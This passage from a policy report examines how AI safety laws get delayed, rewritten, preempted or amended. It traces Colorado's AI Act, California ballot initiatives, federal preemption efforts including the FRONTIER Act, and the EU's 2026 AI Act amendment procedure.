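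Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, cited in Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), he warned that the act was complex and could add to a patchwork of state laws. Soon afterwards, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to revise it. All three were Democrats. Companies therefore knew within weeks that the act might change, which gave them a reason to lobby and little reason to spend money on compliance.

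In the 2025 regular session, legislators failed to agree on a revision or pass a delay. Polis then added the act to the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall. Legislators introduced four competing bills on the act, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. One bill would have repealed the act and replaced it with a different approach. Rodriguez's own bill, SB 25B-004, would have rewritten the act around transparency.

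On Sunday, August 24, consumer advocates and the technology industry seemed close to a deal, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez gave up on the rewrite and changed his bill so that it only postponed the law to June 30, 2026. The House passed it 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that all three senators who voted no were Democrats, as were all but two of the opponents in the House. Representative Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored the bill, withdrew her name and urged colleagues to vote against it because she thought the large technology companies had refused to compromise.

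Changing the date took a week, after more than a year of failed talks about the law's substance. Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, shows that Rodriguez introduced the bill on August 21 and Polis signed it on August 28.

Business Law Today's article argued at the time that the industry had not really won, because Colorado's act was still standing. The text was indeed unchanged, but the delay gave the act's opponents another regular session in which to change it. By then they also had new help from Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, which criticized only Colorado's by name, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) points out.

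On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. One of its arguments was that the act's discrimination rules would force developers to make their models' answers fit the state's preferred views. About two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt under the December order to invalidate a state AI law.

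Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case while legislators worked on a revision of the act. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an arrangement under which the state would not penalize any violation until at least two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the act, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported.

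The revision itself took about two weeks. The legislature began considering the bill on May 1 and passed it on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. The House voted 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said in KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

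xAI's lawsuit and the law's approaching start date probably hurried legislators into a compromise whose terms others had already worked out. Polis had formed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, which delivered its draft in March, before xAI sued. In late April, StateScoop noted that no legislator had yet introduced a bill based on that draft, with the session due to end in mid-May.

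The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old text and enacts a shorter set of duties in the same part of the state code. Businesses must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the AI's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

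The general duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments are gone. A general chatbot falls outside the law if its maker does not market it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to do so before suing. This requirement expires in 2030 unless a later legislature renews it.

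The new duties start on January 1, 2027, almost a year after the original date. Read literally, the repeal also takes effect only then, so the old duties would have been in force for the second half of 2026. This would have had little practical effect, because the April court order kept the attorney general from penalizing anyone who ignored them.

Legislators also attached a "safety clause", a declaration that the act is necessary for public peace, health or safety. In Colorado, this clause prevents voters from petitioning for a referendum on the act, and adding it takes no more votes than passing an ordinary bill. California requires a two-thirds vote for the same protection.

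The pressure continued after the rewrite. In October 2026 the attorney general published draft rules under the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. If the attorney general agreed, the state would in effect have postponed its AI law a third time.

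### How far Colorado's experience applies to frontier laws

Colorado's act had an unusually wide range of opponents because it affected employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and schools, as well as the companies that sold them software. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers, and most legislators have none of them in their districts. At least one of those developers, Anthropic, publicly supported the bill. A frontier AI law is therefore likely to face fewer local complaints, although the companies it covers are rich enough to lobby hard on their own.

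The states also left different amounts of time between signature and the first duties. Colorado left 20 months, and its legislature held four sessions in that time, two of them special. New York's original text left 90 days, and both chambers passed the rewrite within that time. California left about three months, during which its legislature did not meet. States weakened two of these three laws before enforcing them.

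With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence, and Hochul had secured her changes before she signed. But a law is plausibly easier to change before it takes effect, because companies can base their objections on predicted costs and regulators have no record of incidents or reports to answer them with. Companies that have already paid to comply also gain less from a repeal. A state that wants to keep a frontier safety duty should probably bring it into effect before the next legislative session, even if the first version is modest.

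### Laws that voters pass themselves

California gives stronger protection to statutes that voters pass by ballot initiative. Citizens can put a proposed statute on the ballot by collecting signatures, without going through the legislature or the governor. Under Article II, section 10 of the state constitution, the legislature can amend or repeal a statute passed this way only with voters' approval, unless the statute itself allows changes without it. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* describes the same rule.

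In 1974 California voters passed the Political Reform Act, which regulates campaign money. In 2025 the legislature and the governor agreed on a bill to allow public financing of campaigns, which would have conflicted with prohibitions since added to the act. They could not put the change into force themselves, so it went to voters as Proposition 4 on the November 2026 ballot.

Two AI proposals almost took this route. In October 2025, a week after Newsom vetoed a bill restricting children's use of chatbots, the advocacy group Common Sense Media filed an initiative that copied much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI filed a rival initiative, and on January 9, 2026, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required age-appropriate content and independent safety audits,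 and limited the sale of children's data. It needed 546,651 valid signatures to qualify for the ballot.

Other child-safety groups opposed the OpenAI-backed ballot measure, partly because it would have been hard to change. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy pointed out that later amendments would need two thirds of the legislature, which would make it difficult to respond to new dangers. California's constitution doesn't set that threshold. The drafters of each initiative decide whether the legislature may amend it and by what majority, although LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* presents the two-thirds vote as the rule for ballot measures generally.

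OpenAI had dropped the initiative by February 12, when Fairplay (2026), one of the groups opposing it, welcomed the decision. No AI measure reached the ballot. *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers to November Ballot* (California Secretary of State, 2026) lists all 14 statewide propositions, which cover subjects such as taxes, housing bonds and voter identification.

Bennett's objection is stronger for frontier AI than for most subjects. An initiative written in 2024 might have set a computing threshold that later, more efficient models could fall below, and legislators would have needed another statewide vote to lower it. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting the legislature make some changes itself. Proposition 24, a privacy law that California voters passed in 2020, lets a simple majority of the legislature amend it as long as the changes further its purpose.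 If a frontier safety initiative had that clause, legislators could strengthen it, and a company or citizen could ask a court to strike down an amendment that weakened it.

Of the three states with frontier laws, only California lets citizens pass statutes by initiative. New York has no citizens' initiative, and Illinois allows one only for constitutional changes to the legislature's structure. Colorado also lets citizens propose statutes, but its legislature can amend them afterwards by an ordinary majority. An initiative there would avoid the governor's veto but give the law little extra protection from later amendment.

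### Does one-party control make a state law safer?

Democrats kept the governorships of California and New York in the elections of November 3, 2026. In California, Xavier Becerra defeated the Republican Steve Hilton with nearly 60% of the vote on election night (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026, *Xavier Becerra elected as California’s next governor, AP projects*). He replaces Newsom in January. Hilton had always been a long shot, according to CalMatters (2026, *Democrat Xavier Becerra coasts to victory over Republican Steve Hilton for governor*), because registered Democrats vastly outnumber Republicans and no Republican has won the office since Arnold Schwarzenegger. In New York, Hochul easily defeated Bruce Blakeman to win her second full term (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*).

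These results make a partisan repeal unlikely in the next four years. Neither state will have a new governor who campaigned against the other party's AI law, as Trump did against Biden's order. Hochul has little reason to change a statute that she rewrote to her liking. Becerra is harder to predict, because he took no part in negotiating SB 53.

The main disputes over state AI laws so far have been among Democrats. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the children's chatbot bill after a Democratic legislature passed them. Hochul made a Democratic legislature rewrite RAISE. In Colorado, a Democratic governor asked for the changes, a Democratic majority leader wrote them, and most of the legislators who voted against the 2025 delay were Democrats defending the original act. Republicans had too few seats to decide any of these outcomes.

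A dominant party can also act faster than a divided government if its leaders change their minds. After the 2024 elections, Democrats held 60 of the 80 seats in California's Assembly and 30 of the 40 in its Senate, more than the two thirds needed to pass an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately and is not subject to a referendum. Majorities of that size could repeal SB 53 this way without Republican votes. In a closely divided legislature, the minority party could block such a bill.

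## Can Washington override a state law, and would a federal statute last longer?

Federal law can also end a frontier safety duty in a state statute without any vote in the state. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers, SB 53 would stay in California's code, but the state's attorney general could no longer enforce it.

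Congress has not overridden state frontier AI laws. Trump tried to do part of this through Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, but a year later no court had struck down a state frontier AI law because of it.

### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. The clearest AI example is Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits or reporting safety incidents. States could still apply their general laws to developers, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

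Courts might have to settle what "new" means in that clause. SB 53 was in force before the bill was introduced, so California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new. But the sponsors aimed the clause at the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Courts can find field preemption without an explicit clause when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that they infer it left the states no room. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety. No federal statute covers AI nearly as thoroughly. A company challenging a state AI law might try the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. But the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors free markets, points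 out that courts have not held that this act occupies the field. A future federal licensing system for frontier models might occupy it.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this argument about Colorado's original AI Act, saying a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The FTC argued that Colorado's rules against discrimination pushed developers to alter accurate answers, and that presenting the altered answers as accurate would deceive users, which federal law forbids.

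### Why Trump could not preempt state laws by order

An executive order cannot displace a state statute (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). So in Order 14365, Trump told officials to use lawsuits, grant conditions and the existing powers of federal agencies (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Trump had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. Its best-known case is xAI's suit against Colorado, which the department joined in April 2026. The department argued that the state's 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because a company trying to prevent unequal outcomes would have to take race, sex and religion into account. The department relied on the Constitution directly rather than on preemption, because Congress had passed no AI statute that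 Colorado's act could conflict with.

By late October, the court hearing the suit had not ruled the act invalid. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Colorado's pause in enforcement was still in place that month. Even a federal victory would do little to affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither regulates discrimination.

Opponents of a frontier statute would more likely argue that it violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, or that it burdens interstate commerce. xAI has brought free-speech cases without the task force and lost the initial rulings in two of them. In one, a federal district court refused to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. xAI appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has defended the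 law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency. This case is the closest existing test for SB 53, which also requires disclosure, but a court's refusal to block a law early in a case does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The other case concerns Minnesota's ban on apps that make fake nude images. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. In September the court declined to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. The court's reasons were about timing more than free speech, so the ruling gives other states only limited assurance that similar bans would survive a free-speech challenge.

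An argument based on interstate commerce would also be harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the housing of pigs even though most of the farmers who had to change their practices were in other states. SB 53 similarly affects companies wherever they train their models.

**Grant conditions.** Trump told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and to make states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some of the remaining money in BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. A state that lost money could sue, arguing that Congress attached no such condition when it created the program in 2021.

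The threat has not visibly deterred states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the objections of a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. Six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). None of the three states with frontier laws has repealed its law to protect its broadband money.

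**Agency powers.** Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The commission published only a proposal, on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late according to the dates in Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). By then, the news service Stateline noted, Colorado's legislature had voted to repeal the provision the commission was attacking.

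The proposal is also legally weak. A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law, but it lacks the force of a regulation. Jung (2026) had warned in February, in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, that the commission had little power to preempt state consumer law. The International Center for Law & Economics later wrote that the usual forms of implied preemption "fit poorly" with the FTC's statute. Both the center and Jung's employer, TechFreedom, are generally skeptical of regulation, so these doubts do not come only from supporters of state AI laws.

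The commission's proposal would hardly affect the duties of frontier developers. It targets companies that secretly steer their models' answers toward an ideology or some other undisclosed goal, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). Duties such as publishing a risk framework or reporting a stolen model don't require a developer to change any answer the model gives.

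Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones. Such a standard could displace much of SB 53 if courts upheld it. But the commission's powers come mainly from statutes on telephone, radio, television and cable services, and a court might well doubt that they extend to the safety of AI models.

### What Congress has tried

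House Republicans first tried a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which they added to a tax and spending bill in 2025. It contained no federal safety duties to replace the state ones. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, after objections from both parties and from Republican governors, who raised child safety and states' rights. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, then voted to remove it.

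That November, Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and members of both parties are reluctant to block. That attempt failed too, and Trump signed Order 14365 the next month.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a statute. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House did not want states to regulate AI development at all, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and would still decide where companies can build data centers and how their own schools and police forces use AI.

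Proposals since then have offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It borrowed many of the frontier provisions in state law and would have suspended, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

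On July 23 the same two members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no end date. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that same day and lists no later step.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was one on electricity costs, News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

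On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses that month, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed by then will expire. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the committees have to start over.

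### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July version uses SB 53's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.

A "large" developer would also have to publish and follow a risk framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The federal test would therefore cover some laboratories below the revenue threshold in California and New York.

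The very largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The organization could examine unredacted company records at any time, and it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger. Section 8 would make this the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

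An executive order could not bind a president in that way. If Section 8 had been law in June 2026, Commerce could not have used an export-control letter to stop Anthropic's models on that ground. Officials might still have acted by citing a different danger, such as espionage, and courts would have had to decide whether that was their real reason.

### How Congress makes and repeals a statute

A federal bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, and most never leave committee. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, which in the House is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before it can vote on a bill. Both chambers must agree on identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives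 and 67 senators at full attendance. It overrode one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term.

Repealing or amending a federal statute takes the same steps as passing one. If Congress had put Biden's reporting duty into a statute in 2024, Trump could not have ended it on his first day in office. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so they would have needed seven Democrats to end debate on a repeal bill.

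The Senate can avoid the 60-vote threshold by using a "reconciliation" bill on taxes and spending, which can pass by simple majority once a budget resolution allows it. House Republicans put their AI moratorium in such a bill. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose, so a plain repeal of a safety duty would probably not qualify.

Congress's attempts to undo the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, show what reconciliation can and cannot do. In 2017 Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and had promised for years to repeal the law. Their last major attempt that summer failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, although they needed only a simple majority. In December they used a reconciliation bill to cut the penalty for not having insurance to zero, but the statute still required people to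 have it. A later Congress might try to cut the FRONTIER Act's fines the same way, but that would be harder to justify as a budget measure because fines on a few AI developers would probably raise far less than the insurance penalty did.

The Senate majority can also change the 60-vote threshold. It did so for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, but has kept the threshold for ordinary bills.

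### Why the same hurdles protect the states

Passing a federal frontier AI statute, repealing one, and preempting state laws all require the same votes in Congress. Those votes are hard to get, which protects SB 53 and the RAISE Act until Congress acts. Republicans held both houses and the presidency throughout 2025 and most of 2026 but could not pass a preemption law.

From January 2027 a preemption bill will need Democratic votes in both chambers. A Democratic frontier bill without preemption will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. A statute is therefore most likely to pass if it combines the safety duties Democrats want with the relief from state laws Republicans want.

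Trahan's floor makes that trade harder. Developers would have to meet the federal duties and any stricter ones in New York or Illinois, so they would gain less from the bill than from the July version. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor would "leave industry with the same patchwork it has now". The change will please many Democrats, but Trump and Senate Republicans may see little reason to accept it.

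### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard point out that a developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so a strict rule in California can shape what people in Texas get, although Texans did not elect California's legislators. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). His cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the July bill imperfect but thought it important to have one that could pass.

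Unlike states, federal agencies also hold classified intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programs, and they can negotiate with other governments. Without that intelligence, a state office may not know how to interpret an incident report.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. He counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the frontier statutes apply to a handful of developers and closely resemble one another. Removing only the frontier statutes would therefore save far less.

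### The case for state authority

Defenders of state authority can point out that states have acted first, with California's duties in force since January 2026, while Congress has yet to pass any. If Congress displaced the state duties and then wrote weak rules, or let an agency take years to write strong ones, developers could have fewer or weaker duties than they do now.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, acknowledged that the FRONTIER Act had fixed some problems in the June draft but still objected to the bill's preemption clause. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California protects employees who raise concerns, and that protection would probably survive the July bill because the preemption clause covers only disclosure,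 auditing and incident reporting by developers.

Some experts want a federal statute but oppose the proposed terms. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be welcome. The July bill partly addressed both points. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the July bill favorably, singled out the power to suspend a dangerous model as a unique provision.

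### Would a federal duty outlast the state ones?

The text of a federal statute would probably last longer than the text of a state statute. California's Democrats could repeal SB 53 without Republican votes, and New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act within months. At the federal level, one party rarely holds the House, 60 Senate seats and the presidency at once.

The FRONTIER Act's duties might be easier to change than its text. A new under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks and could later revise them. This official could also raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but the summary of the bill mentions no power to lower them. An administration hostile to the law could therefore exempt some companies without an act of Congress, while a supportive one could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained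 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Changing those regulations would require public comment and reasons that a court could review, so the under secretary could not do it quickly. The bill also lets state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal duties, which would help if Washington stopped enforcing them. But in verification cases, and perhaps others, a state cannot sue a developer while a federal suit over the same violation is pending. An administration could therefore delay state suits by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

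With the July version's preemption clause, nearly all frontier safety duties in the United States would depend on this one statute and the officials who run it. Weakening the statute would weaken protection everywhere, because states could not fill the gap. If the statute set only a floor, California, New York and Illinois could keep any stricter duties, and a change of president would not remove them. These duties would be more durable with a floor than with either a preemptive federal statute or state laws alone, but a floor also seems to be the version Congress and Trump are least likely to enact.

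However, a state statute that federal law preempts stays on the books unless the state repeals it, and it can generally take effect again if Congress lifts the preemption. The Supreme Court accepted a similar result in *In re Rahrer* (1891), when it let Kansas apply its existing alcohol ban to liquor from other states once Congress allowed it, without requiring the legislature to pass the ban again. If a later Congress repealed the whole FRONTIER Act, SB 53 could become enforceable the same day. If it repealed only the safety duties and kept the preemption clause, developers would owe neither the federal duties nor the state ones.

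## What must happen before an EU regulation can be changed?

EU lawmakers can amend or repeal a regulation only by adopting another one. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, which applies to the AI Act, the European Commission must propose the change, Parliament must vote for it, and at least 15 of the 27 national governments must agree to it in the Council. In 2026 the three institutions used this procedure to postpone much of the AI Act, but left its frontier safety duties unchanged. The process took just over eight months.

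### Who has to agree, and when

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, including repeals. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can request a proposal by a majority of all its members, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Even if most members of Parliament opposed the AI Act, they could not vote on a repeal until the Commission proposed one. In the US, any member of Congress can introduce a repeal bill.

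After the Commission makes a proposal, Article 294 of the European Union's (2020) consolidated treaty text allows up to three readings.

| Stage | Majority in Parliament | Majority in the Council | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Votes cast | Qualified majority | None |
| Second reading | All members, to amend or reject | Qualified majority to accept Parliament's amendments; unanimity if the Commission opposes them | Three months for each |
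| Conciliation | Parliament's delegation | Qualified majority | Six weeks |
| Third reading | Votes cast | Qualified majority | Six weeks |

At first reading, Parliament adopts its version of the text. If the Council accepts that wording, it becomes law. Otherwise the Council sends back its own version, and Parliament needs the votes of 361 of its 720 members to amend or reject it, so absences make it harder to stop a repeal at this stage. If Parliament does nothing for three months, the Council's version becomes law.

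If the Council then refuses any of Parliament's amendments, a committee with equal numbers from each institution tries to write a joint text. Both institutions must approve that text, or the proposal fails.

In practice, most files are agreed at first reading. Negotiators from the three institutions meet privately in a trilogue, agree on a text, and take it back to Parliament and the Council for approval. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) counts 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024. In those years, 86% of laws passed at first reading and the rest early in the second. Files took an average of 17 months when they passed at first reading and 39 months when they went to a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

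A qualified majority in the Council requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains that a blocking minority must include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy therefore could not block a law without a fourth country, even though they have nearly half the EU's people. Thirteen countries could block one however small their populations. An abstention in the Council has the effect of a vote against, while in a first-reading vote in Parliament it doesn't count for either side.

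### Why one national election cannot repeal a regulation

France elects a president in spring 2027. If the winner wanted to end the AI Act, the new government would first have to persuade the Commission to propose a repeal. France has one vote in the Council and about 15% of the EU's population, so at least 14 other member states would then have to agree. The new government also could not replace France's members of the European Parliament, who serve until 2029.

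France's members of the European Parliament could not decide the matter alone. When Parliament approved the 2026 changes to the AI Act, 7 French members voted in favor, 9 voted against and 57 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The bill passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and would have passed even if all 81 French members had opposed it.

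France also could not repeal the act for itself, because national courts must set aside national laws that conflict with an EU regulation. A government can sometimes weaken an EU law by not enforcing it, but France could not weaken the duties on general-purpose models this way, because only the Commission enforces them.

A country can escape an EU regulation by leaving the EU, but that is slow. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, and EU law continued to apply there until the end of 2020. A developer based in a country that left would still have to comply with the AI Act for any model it sold in the remaining member states.

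If France, Italy, Spain and Poland all elected governments opposed to the act, their combined population would be large enough to block any attempt to strengthen it. To repeal it, they would still need the support of 11 more governments, Parliament and the Commission.

### A proposal has much less protection

These hurdles apply only after Parliament and the Council have adopted a law. Until then, the Commission can withdraw its proposal, as it did with the AI Liability Directive. A directive, unlike a regulation, sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws.

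The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on September 28, 2022, to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output unless the company disproved it. The directive would have given developers another financial reason to be careful, though it imposed no safety duty on frontier AI.

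Parliament and the Council were still at first reading in February 2025. That month, the Commission announced in its yearly work program that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, objected, but Parliament had no vote on the decision. The Commission completed the withdrawal later that year.

On the same day in 2022, the Commission had also proposed an update to the EU's general product liability rules that would extend them to software. Parliament and the Council adopted that directive in October 2024, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. The Commission can no longer withdraw it, so repealing it would take a new proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

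In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must give reasons for withdrawing a proposal and may not use withdrawal as a general veto. But the Court upheld the withdrawal in that case because Parliament and the Council were about to change the proposal so much that it would no longer achieve its purpose. The Commission can therefore sometimes stop Parliament and the Council from turning a modest amendment to a regulation into something quite different.

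### How the EU amended the AI Act in 250 days

Duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would start the duties once the standards were ready, or by a fixed date for each group of systems at the latest.

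The Council settled its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament settled its own on March 26 by 569 votes to 45. By the final stage of the talks, the institutions agreed on postponing the high-risk duties and on the new dates, according to Conventus Law.

Negotiators planned to finish on April 28 but gave up after 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). They disagreed about whether the AI Act should keep applying directly to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, medical devices and toys.

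When talks on a new law fail, the existing law normally stays in force and little changes. During the AI Act talks, however, the existing law was about to impose duties that both sides had already agreed to postpone. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that companies might still have to comply by August 2. The deadline probably made both sides more willing to compromise over products, since a long dispute would have prevented the delay they both wanted.

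Negotiators reached a deal early on May 7. Most of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission would have to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. For the other products, the Commission could limit particular requirements of the AI Act where product law already protected people at least as well.

The Council then promised in a letter of May 13 to approve the text if Parliament adopted it, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Two parliamentary committees backed the deal on June 2 by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026), and the full Parliament approved it on June 16. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that ministers adopted it on June 29 at a Council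 meeting on employment, health and consumer affairs. Ministers responsible for any policy area can adopt a law once the member states' ambassadors have cleared it.

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on July 8. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. That was 250 days after the proposal, less than half the recent average for legislation adopted at first reading.

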